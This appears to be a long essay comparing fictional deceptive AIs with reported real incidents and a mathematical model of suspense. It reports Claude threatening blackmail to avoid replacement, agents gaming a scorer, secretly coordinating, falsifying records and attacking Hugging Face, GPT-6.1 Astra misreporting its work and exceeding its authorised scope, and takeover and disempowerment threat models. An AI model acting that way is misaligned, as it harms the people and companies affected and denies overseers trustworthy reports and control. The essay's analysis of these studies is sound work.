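Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a more elaborate test in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the testers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to its email. The messages showed that another AI system was about to replace Claude and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also prompted Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead.

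Models from other companies did similar things. According to The Jerusalem Post, which cites TechCrunch, they often disobeyed explicit instructions not to act harmfully, and behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real. The rates depend a lot on the model and the scenario. In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, the blackmail rate started at 65%. Claude Sonnet 4, though, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

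Everything in the blackmail scenario serves the plot. Claude is under threat, and the emails it reads reveal a secret about the man threatening it. The testers also left Claude only two real options, accepting its replacement or trying blackmail. Nathan's hidden test in *Ex Machina* has much the same flaw, since Ava can pass it only by using Caleb.

Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), object to this kind of evidence. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Herb Terrace trained one of the apes, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and hoped to take him to Africa as an interpreter. Terrace then reviewed the video recordings and found that the humans had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

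Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers may be prompting AI models in a similar way. They report that the researchers behind the blackmail study admitted in supplementary material that they had ruled out other ways of meeting the goal, put the model under strong pressure and arranged other details to encourage blackmail. The study therefore shows that models can blackmail, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

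Summerfield and colleagues also think that the cover story makes some results sound worse than they are. In some tests, researchers tell a model both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. As a comparison, Summerfield's team suggests telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. A model that wavered between the two would show the same confusion over conflicting instructions, but nobody would call this a threat to humanity. They note that newspapers often report the more menacing versions with references to Skynet.

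Some of these criticisms have good answers. A contrived test of an AI model can be worth running even if it can't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use, just as carmakers learn from crashing cars into concrete walls, which drivers seldom do. Mere obedience is also a poor explanation for the blackmail if models did harmful things that their instructions had forbidden. They behaved worse when they stated that the situation was real, which suggests that they weren't just playing along with a test, though those statements could have been part of the performance.

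Some newer cases are less theatrical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and coached whistleblowers, which is closer to ordinary office misconduct. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

Kutasov and colleagues regard the blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure in Claude's training. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the ones it had trained on. So once developers have trained a model on a test, a good result on it proves much less, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

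### The attack on Hugging Face

The engineer in the blackmail test was fictional, but in July 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked a real company during a test. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when hundreds of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later, and had since isolated its tests more thoroughly so that the AIs "cannot escape and infiltrate other companies".

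That description is accurate, since the agents did get out of their test and into another company's systems. But "escape" and "infiltrate" suggest a prisoner or a spy, whose goal is to get out or get in. In an early account based on what OpenAI had said, The Decoder reported a more mundane motive, which was to steal the solutions to the test.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had discovered a way to message each other. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

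Because of an oversight by ExploitGym's designers, many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the problems. But they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify anyone who had cheated. So they began large joint projects to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. They had less reason to steal answers, because they could already produce them.

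As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned this check on. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked a real company to get past the check.

This was reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score is meant to measure. The agents were trying to pass their test, whereas Ava wants to escape hers, yet people mostly described the cheating as a break-out. The Decoder's version was more accurate because it mentioned the benchmark, though METR's investigators think that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing solutions.

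Some of the drama in the press coverage was real, though. When one agent found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents with little left to lose ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would help the rest, and recruiters pressured others to do the same. The motive doesn't make the attack harmless, either. The agents joined in even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks.

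Much of the activity did involve concealment. Agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained some falsified material, all of it in small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning about this was always about fooling the automated scorer. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His example of the most severe cases is an agent that proposed a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly.

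So the agents made many attempts to deceive, but their target was usually a program. Charles Ofria's organisms similarly evolved to play dead in front of an automatic test, though the agents also wrote down what they were trying to do. Having a program as the target is only partly reassuring, because a false record meant for a program can still mislead a person who reads it.

The investigators' conclusions about motive are tentative. They rely largely on notes the agents wrote while working, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how well such notes reflect what a model is doing. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators had AI systems do much of the reading. One of those systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they may have missed more sophisticated falsification, since it would have been harder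 to detect. OpenAI agreed on the scope of the investigation with them and could remove non-public information from their report.

OpenAI may have noticed nothing for a week because it wasn't watching its agents carefully enough. Fortune reports that the company responded partly by monitoring them more closely, which fits this explanation. It is also simpler than the explanation a film would probably give, that the agents were hiding from the company.

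### Do models learn this from fiction?

Perhaps the blackmail test looks like a thriller because Claude behaved like a character in one. Language models learn from human writing, including many stories in which an AI turns on its makers. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* discusses whether models imitate those stories. Alexander Turner, who studies the idea at Google DeepMind, told the magazine that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

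Turner observed that real misbehaviour looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they are looking for, or the predictions may have taught the models to misbehave. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article favoured the first explanation. He argued that an AI in a story resists being switched off because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal, and that a real AI could reach the same conclusion without reading about it.

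Keavney, who writes on LessWrong, proposed a test in *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*. A researcher describes a hypothetical language model in trouble, in either dramatic or plain language, then asks a real model either to write a science-fiction story about what happens next or to predict realistically what would happen. The test uses all four combinations of wording and task.

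If the model in the story misbehaves more than the one in the prediction, the real model has at least learned what fictional AIs tend to do. Comparing the two realistic predictions is more interesting, because if dramatic wording makes the real model predict worse behaviour even there, fiction may be affecting how it judges real situations.

Keavney ran a preliminary version on ChatGPT and Claude, but this design can't settle the question because, as Keavney conceded in reply to a comment, it measures predictions about an imaginary AI rather than real misbehaviour. The right comparison is also unclear. Real situations contain names, personal details and colourful language too, so the plain version isn't necessarily more realistic.

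Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea more directly by training four fairly small language models from scratch on different text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a good action and a bad one. The questions were drawn from articles and textbooks, but the researchers had based the extra documents only on those from articles.

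| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

These results suggest that training text about AI affects a model's choices. The extra documents about bad AIs made only a modest difference, however, and none on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. With a prompt telling them to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of what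 we would expect if models simply imitated their training text.

The experiment also can't tell us much about fiction in particular. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as material about evil robots such as HAL, and the added documents mixed film summaries and science-fiction passages with research papers, news articles and lectures.

Published research may be as much of a problem as novels. Transformer reports that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own safety experiments, probably because the published transcripts were in its training data. This is one of the clearest known examples of such imitation.

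Kutasov and colleagues have the most direct evidence about the blackmail. They think that Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story, then acted the way its pretraining data suggested an AI would. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with few examples of how to behave when it could take actions itself. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that it was partly playing a role, though it still behaved fairly badly when the AI was called Claude.

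They also trained a model on the opposite kind of story, in which AIs behave admirably, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the model can't simply have learned the right answer to the test.

This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that other fiction caused the original misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% without using any stories about AI. They say only that Claude "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction.

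The press made the explanation sound more certain. The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". The idea that people's warnings about AI brought about the thing they feared should be treated carefully, partly because it makes such an excellent plot twist.

### Deception in the newest models

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) makes the model sound like a crook. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the problem more mildly in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what work it had done.

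The headline has some basis. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. But the cause isn't clear from these reports. The model may have misdescribed its work to win approval or to hide something it wasn't allowed to do, and either would be strategic deception. Or it may have picked up a habit of writing reports that sound complete, or lost track of what it had done.

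The model's other fault was carrying on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* connects this to a reduction in "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to train a system to push through obstacles without also going beyond its limits. An agent can therefore overstep because it is trying to do what the user asked, even if it has no secret goal.

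OpenAI plans to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour and keep using the same base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This could teach a model to report its work honestly, but if the graders can't check the work, it could also teach the model to write reports that convince them.

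OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it did release in September, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that when AISI tested the model in simulations before release, it carried out an unauthorised attack on software that other programs depend on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and in some runs it attacked even though its instructions had explicitly ruled out such targets.

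Using a false identity to win a developer's trust is strategic deception, and the target here was a person, though a simulated one. But AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do this. AISI also cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour. A model that treats the scenario as unreal may attack more readily, so a test can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

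The opposite worry is that Astra behaves well because it recognises a test. Transformer notes that the model is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, so it might only be pretending to behave well. A model that recognises a test may still be honest, as a student may be in an exam, but good results are then weaker evidence, for the reason Bostrom gave.

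None of these accounts describes a complete treacherous turn. GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior was closer to what Baum and colleagues call the sordid stumble, because it misbehaved in front of its evaluators while they could still withhold it from the public.

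## Why deception is easy to stage

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it misbehaved during testing. Testing ought to work that way, but it leaves little plot for a film. A thriller usually needs the evaluators to miss something, and a machine that deceives them is a convenient explanation for why they do.

A screenwriter looking for a plot wants roughly five things: an agent with a goal, an identifiable victim, a gap between what two people know, a decision that matters, and a reveal. Strategic deception has most of these built in. It requires a deceiver with a goal and a victim who believes something false, and it nearly always leads to a decision, because a lie is seldom much use unless the victim acts on it. The reveal is optional, since some deceivers are never caught.

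| Case | Agent and aim | Victim | What the victim doesn't know | The decision | When the audience learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex Machina* | Ava, to get out | Caleb | Her affection may be an act | Whether to change the locks | At the end, along with Caleb |
| *2001* | HAL, to stay switched on | Poole and Bowman | HAL has read their lips | Whether to disconnect him | Well before the victims |
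| The *Mission: Impossible* films | The Entity, to survive | A submarine crew, Ethan, then governments | Their sonar, radio and records are false | Whether to fire, or whom to believe | Early enough that nobody in the cinema trusts it |
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Claude, to avoid replacement | A fictional engineer | Claude has read about his affair | Whether to go ahead with the replacement | At once |
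| The attack on Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents, to fool a scorer | A company and a computer program | The agents are working together | None during the attack | Afterwards, from investigators |

The blackmail test differs from the other examples because Claude makes its threat openly, but it resembles the middle of *2001*. In both, a machine comes across a private conversation, learns that people may be about to get rid of it, and knows more about them than they realise.

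The attack on Hugging Face involved plenty of deception but would be the hardest of the five to film. The deception mainly fooled an automatic scorer, which can't show a reaction on screen, and no single person had to make a fateful choice during the attack. Reporters who wrote about an "escape" were perhaps adding the drama that the story lacked.

The films differ most in when they reveal the deception to the audience. Garland waits until the end, while Kubrick reveals it early. McQuarrie's audience never has much reason to trust the Entity, so the tension has to come from whether Ethan will beat it.

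### Suspense as a quantity

*Suspense and Surprise*, by the economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), gives a way to calculate how much this timing matters. It starts from the idea that people enjoy changes in their own beliefs, whether they are reading a mystery or watching tennis. The audience in its model is rational and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

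In their definition, a moment has more suspense when the audience's next belief has greater variance, measured as its average squared distance from the present belief. Suspense therefore depends on everything that might happen next. A moment has more surprise when the audience's belief has just moved further, which depends only on what happened.

Let *p* be the audience's belief that the AI is sincere. In the simplest version of the model,

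- suspense before a scene = √(expected value of (next *p* − current *p*)²)
- surprise after it = the distance *p* has moved.

Suppose the audience's belief about Ava is at 50%, and she is about to answer a question that will move it to either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. The squared change is 0.04 either way, so the suspense and the surprise that follows are both 0.2. If the audience knows that the answer can't affect its opinion of her, both are zero.

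The two measures give different values when one outcome is unlikely. An audience that is 90% sure that Ava can be trusted and is about to learn the truth feels a suspense of 0.3. Its belief then moves by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the other time.

A writer can't create unlimited suspense this way. If viewers expected the next scene to make them trust the AI more on average, they would already trust it more. It follows that changes in a rational audience's belief are uncorrelated from one scene to the next, and their variances simply add up. If the truth comes out by the end, the final belief is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). That is the total for the whole film, however the writer arranges the scenes. Ely and colleagues call it a "budget of variance". (They add up the changes for both possible answers, sincere and insincere,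 which doubles the variances but makes no difference to the comparisons here.)

At *p* = 0.5 the variance budget is 0.25. A writer who divides it equally among ten scenes gives each a variance of 0.025 and a suspense of about 0.16, for a total of about 1.6. Putting the whole budget into one scene would yield only 0.5. Spreading the variance out produces more suspense because suspense grows with the square root of the variance, so each addition to the same scene adds less than the one before.

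Suppose the AI hides its aims so well that the audience is 98% sure it is trustworthy. The budget falls to 0.0196, less than a twelfth of what it was. Even if the writer divides this equally among ten scenes, the total suspense is only about 0.44. If the AI is a perfect liar, the first nine scenes reveal nothing and so have no suspense, and the last has 0.14. But when the betrayal comes, the audience's belief drops by 0.98. That is nearly twice the surprise of a betrayal the audience thought was an even bet, though the story has less than a tenth of the suspense that an even bet could supply over ten scenes.

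The result of the calculation is the same if the audience is 98% sure that the machine is lying. McQuarrie is in roughly this position with the Entity. Nobody wonders whether it is benevolent, so the question of its sincerity can't hold the audience's attention for two long films.

### The trouble with always having a twist

The big surprise also depends on the audience believing that the AI is 98% likely to be sincere. A rational audience would believe that only if about 98 in 100 films with the same opening ended with an honest machine, and robot thrillers end that way less often. People who have seen a trailer for *Ex Machina* probably already doubt Ava when the film starts.

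Ely and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary mystery writer, Mrs X. After building a strong case against the butler, she is tempted to reveal on the last page that the maid did it. If she does this in every book, her readers will stop believing the case against the obvious suspect, and the twist will no longer surprise them. To keep her twists surprising, she has to publish some books in which the obvious suspect is guilty, even though those books are duller. The economists suspect that competition makes this harder, since no writer wants to publish the dull book.

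In *How to Create Suspense*, a radio programme based on the paper, Dubner says he finds M. Night Shyamalan's films less and less thrilling. Shyamalan is famous for twist endings, so his audience may have learned to expect them. Writers of films about treacherous AI collectively face the same problem. Each betrayal makes the next a little less surprising, and almost no films show a robot that passes its test and turns out to be fine.

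Ely and colleagues show how a writer can create the most suspense about a question with two answers. Rather than leak the truth steadily, the writer should make the audience slightly surer of what it already thinks in most scenes, and occasionally use a twist to make it favor the other answer. With ten scenes and an audience that starts at 50%, belief in one of the answers should be at 66% or 34% after the first scene, 85% or 15% after the fifth, and 97% or 3% after the ninth. The chance of a twist falls from about 15% in the second scene to under 3% in the tenth, but by then a twist reverses a belief the audience is almost certain of.

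Many smaller reversals create more surprise. With three scenes, for example, the audience's belief should go from 50% to either 25% or 75%, then either return to 50% or reach certainty early. The early endings are disappointing, but without them the audience would know that a reversal was coming. The economists found that the most suspenseful pattern gives rather little surprise, while the most surprising one loses only a little suspense, so a writer who cares about both should lean towards frequent reversals.

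In the last part of *Ex Machina*, Garland keeps giving the audience reasons to change its mind. Nathan says that Ava was only using Caleb, then the doors open and the rescue seems to have worked, then Ava leaves Caleb behind.

### Giving away one secret to create another

In this model, the worst thing a writer can do is reveal everything at once, as a spoiler does. Hitchcock's preference for showing the audience the bomb under the table at the beginning is consistent with this, because it reveals only that there is a bomb. Whether the people at the table will leave in time can stay uncertain for fifteen minutes.

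A story about deception can make viewers wonder both whether the machine is lying and whether its victim will find out in time. Kubrick answers the first question when he cuts to HAL's eye and the astronauts' moving lips, and he leaves the second open through the intermission. If he had kept HAL's lip-reading secret, most viewers would have had little idea that anything was wrong when Poole set off to replace the antenna unit.

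In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the researcher's confidence in the machine doesn't change however many tests it passes, and she would probably be rather bored until it killed her. Ex Machina has to interest an audience for two hours, so the director shows viewers things that an evaluator can't see: a hand on a charging plate, a red eye, a look that passes over Ava's face when Caleb isn't paying attention.

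Audiences also get clues from outside the story. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, note that a reader with few pages left in a detective novel can tell that the solution must be close, while the detective can't. Likewise, a viewer who sees that half an hour of *Ex Machina* is left knows that Caleb's plan is unlikely to be the end of the matter, but an evaluator has no running time to check.

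### Upgrade: a liar among other suspects

In *Upgrade* (2018), Leigh Whannell hides the deceiver until close to the end but gives the audience a different mystery to think about. Going by the model, we might expect the late reveal alone to make a dull film with a good last scene.

Grey Trace, a mechanic who dislikes technology, is riding home with his wife Asha when their self-driving car crashes. Four men kill her and shoot him in the neck, leaving him paralysed. Eron Keen, a rich inventor, offers him a chip called STEM that can move his limbs. STEM then starts talking in Grey's head and offers to help him find the killers. It identifies one from a drone video. In the fight that follows, it persuades Grey to let it control his body temporarily, and it kills the man.

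Eron tries to shut STEM down, and STEM sends Grey to a hacker who removes the restriction that made it need Grey's permission to move his body. When Grey wants to give up the hunt, STEM tells him that Fisk, the gang's leader, will come after them anyway. Before he dies, Fisk admits that someone hired the gang to paralyse Grey so he would need the implant, and messages on Fisk's phone point to Eron. But Eron says STEM has been controlling him all along. STEM wanted a human body, and it takes over Grey's when his mind breaks under the strain. Grey believes he has woken in hospital with Asha alive beside him, while STEM uses his body to kill the detective who has worked out most of this.

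Suppose a viewer, halfway through, gives a 50% chance that the gang acted for its own reasons, 45% that Eron was behind it and 5% that STEM was. Counting every suspect, as Ely and colleagues do, the budget is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.55. If the only question were whether STEM was responsible, the budget, counted the same way, would be less than 0.1. Whannell can therefore keep viewers guessing about the gang and Eron while STEM remains an unlikely suspect, and still cause a large jump in their beliefs when the truth comes out.

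Whannell doesn't hide STEM completely, either. The audience sees early on that it kills very well and wants fewer restrictions. It later makes an automated car crash into the detective's, which might remind an alert viewer of how Grey's troubles began. But Whannell does conceal that STEM planned the whole thing. Until he reveals this, its help and its violence both seem to serve Grey's revenge.

The deception is also cheap to film. STEM is mostly a voice, and because it is implanted in Grey, its victim is always in the shot. The film cost about $3 million and grossed $17 million. Grey approves each of STEM's first steps for what seem like good reasons, much as Caleb works out the details of Ava's escape.

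### System Shock 2: obeying the voice in your ear

In the video game *System Shock 2* (1999), the player is the one deceived. You wake up on a starship whose crew are mostly dead or infected by parasites. An apparent survivor, Dr Janice Polito, guides you over the radio and asks you to meet her on deck four. PC Gamer's *Great moments in PC gaming* describes how you arrive to find that Polito has been dead for a long time, and then the door shuts and the walls dissolve. The voice on the radio belonged to SHODAN, the murderous AI from the first game.

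Viewers of Ex Machina may feel sorry for Caleb, but they took no part in Ava's escape, whereas players of System Shock 2 spend hours doing what SHODAN wants. Ken Levine, who designed and wrote the game, intended the player to feel deceived as well as the character. On the website of his studio, Ghost Story Games, he calls tricking the audience a new idea in games and says that some of the team resisted it.

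The trick works because games teach players to treat the voice that guides them through the opening almost as part of the instructions. They seldom ask whether the speaker might have aims of its own. PC Gamer cites Polito as an early example of such a voice. Readers likewise tend not to suspect a narrator, and Agatha Christie used this in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), where the helpful doctor telling the story turns out to be the murderer.

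Obedience isn't quite the same as trust, though. A player who suspected Polito would still have to follow most of her directions or stop playing, so the designers have already decided whether to obey her, a choice that ought to be the player's. Levine returned to this eight years later in *BioShock*, in which the polite phrase "Would You Kindly" turns out to have been controlling the player's character, according to Kotaku Australia.

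*System Shock 2* reveals its secret sooner than *Upgrade* does. Kotaku Australia places the reveal about midway, while Game Developer writes that it takes several hours but that the player spends most of the game under SHODAN's open direction. Game Developer compares this to Hitchcock's method of giving up the twist early. Before the reveal, the player has little reason to wonder about Polito. Afterwards, she knows that her ally is a killer who despises her, but she has to keep helping because she can't defeat the parasites alone. She now wonders when SHODAN will betray her, rather than whether it will. SHODAN does so after the player has destroyed the parasites and moved SHODAN's program to a second ship.

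SHODAN's return was hardly a secret, since she was on the box. When PC Invasion raised this with the developers, one said they were trying to make the most of having a sequel. In the model's terms, buyers were nearly certain that SHODAN would appear but gave almost no thought to whether Polito was SHODAN, so the designers could reveal her return and still surprise players with Polito's identity.

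Neither work relies only on hiding the deceiver. Whannell gives the audience other suspects, and Levine reveals the liar with much of the game still to play. Two examples can't prove a rule, but they suggest that even writers who love a hidden betrayal need something else to hold the audience's interest before it is revealed.

### Does the model describe real audiences?

Some evidence supports it. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) used a task based on blackjack, in which the experimenters could vary what a player might learn from the next card. The model explained well how much suspense people felt. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) found that suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching in nearly 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League football. So did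 shock, their term for the gap between the odds before the match and the current odds. Shock might suit a con story well, since a good reveal makes us compare the ending with what we believed at the start.

Card games and football are the easiest cases for the model because they have clear odds and no characters who lie to us. Stories may be harder. The Association for Psychological Science's *Spoiler Alert* reports an experiment in which people seemed to enjoy stories more, including mysteries and stories with ironic twists, if they knew the ending beforehand. Ely and colleagues reply that this happened only when the researchers announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. If spoilers do increase enjoyment, readers must get much of their pleasure from something other than changes in belief.

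One obvious candidate is sympathy. The model assumes that the audience cares how things turn out, and the model's paper acknowledges that someone who doesn't will feel little suspense. It suggests giving more weight to outcomes that involve characters we feel for, or to later chapters, when we know them better. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) adapts this approach to fiction, treating each sentence as a change in the state of the story, and gives extra weight to emotional sentences. These weights can reflect that people care about Caleb or HAL, but they don't explain how a writer makes them care.

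The model also doesn't measure theme. A film about whether a butler will steal the silver could have the same pattern of beliefs as *Ex Machina* and would then get the same score. But it would leave out the question of whether anyone had the right to lock Ava up, which for Garland was much of the point. The model can help explain why deception holds attention scene by scene, but not why people are still arguing about Ava years later.

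### Fair clues and undetectable lies

A good twist surprises viewers but also lets them feel, looking back, that they could have seen it coming. Writers of detective fiction call this fair play, and Wagner and colleagues have tried to define it precisely. They imagine a gullible reader, who follows the most obvious clues, and a brilliant one, who makes the best possible use of every clue. A fair mystery misleads the gullible reader but gives the brilliant one enough to identify the culprit.

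They prove that no single way of reading can fully offer both the pleasure of being misled and the pleasure of understanding the clues. Roughly, the sum of how badly a story misleads a reader and how much its clues reveal can't exceed the distance between that reader and the brilliant one. A fair mystery therefore can't badly mislead a reader who uses every clue perfectly. Ordinary readers get both pleasures because they change as they read. They miss the clues at first, then see what the clues meant once they learn the answer.

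The researchers tested this partly by asking people to name the culprit at different points in a story and comparing their answers with those of a language model that played the gullible reader. Over the course of Christie's Poirot stories, people were right about 33 percentage points more often than the model. For Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, the difference was only about 7 points. The comparison covered just five Poirot stories and six Holmes stories, but the result agrees with Christie's reputation for playing fair.

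Fair play is a problem for stories about deceptive AI. A fair film has to include evidence that would have let a careful enough evaluator catch the machine, but Bostrom's argument is about a machine that leaves no such evidence in its test. In a faithful film version, even a brilliant viewer could not predict the betrayal. It would seem to come from nowhere, which many people would call bad writing. The director therefore plants clues, and the audience leaves thinking that a more attentive Caleb would have been safe.

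Some clues show even less. Wagner and colleagues warn of "faux fair play", in which an ending feels solvable only because we now know it. The look on Ava's face after Caleb tells her about Mary in the black-and-white room may be an example. It seems to reveal her deceit once we know how the film ends, but a sincere prisoner who realised that the story was about her might well dislike it too. Suppose a deceitful Ava would show that look 60% of the time and a sincere one 50%. An evaluator who was 50% sure of her sincerity should then be about 45% sure, and that change is too small to justify cancelling the rescue.

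Experience of the genre can also mislead people. In the Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the gullible reader did better than the human readers, possibly because the humans expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect. Similarly, someone who has learned from films what a treacherous machine looks like might watch for flirting and sinister pauses and miss a tidy report of work the machine never did.

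Real deception sometimes leaves clues. Charles Ofria noticed that his organisms' copying rates were climbing, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written while they worked. Garland never gives us that kind of evidence about Ava. Films may therefore make some present-day systems look harder to catch than they are. It is difficult to say how often they make systems look easier to catch, because nobody counts the deceptions that leave no clues.

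## Failures without a deceiver, and attempts to stage them

A machine that lies without leaving clues is hard to put in a fair story, but it still gives the writer a villain. Several researchers think AI could do its worst damage in ways that involve no villain.

### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't follow the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains the upper hand over everyone. He then describes, in two parts, what might happen instead.

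The first part is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check whether the help was good. Machine learning allows far more trial and error than people could manage alone, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. A police force could become very good at reducing reported crime without preventing much crime, and a company at making profits by manipulating its customers.

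People would notice this at first and improve the measures. But Christiano expects the whole system to become too complicated for anyone to correct except by more trial and error, which needs a measurable goal of its own. There may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a while and the system is also good at looking prosperous. A country that slows down falls behind the others.

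These failures involve plenty of deception but no villain. The police might cut complaints by suppressing them, and advisers might manipulate investors into thinking that their money is changing the world. A system can come to use such methods just because they raise its score, as Charles Ofria's organisms evolved to play dead.

In the second part, some systems do seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it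 was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

If such systems survive training, they make themselves useful and look harmless. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. They then stop cooperating, probably during a war or some other emergency. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but with many small systems in place of one large one, so Christiano's essay supports both sides of the argument about deception.

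### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a failure that doesn't require any system to seek power. They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these institutions can't run without us. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. You can buy a cup of coffee because many people worked to supply it, and because you have money, which you probably earned by doing something useful.

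If AI comes to do nearly all work better and more cheaply, institutions will stop needing people. A firm that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. People will have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine may soon have, so fewer people will be skilled and firms will depend more on the machines. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies will have little incentive to listen to its citizens. The companies can also spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, which people might otherwise have used to restrain them.

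In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy booms and people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income, but they have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended, so making individual systems obedient and honest wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

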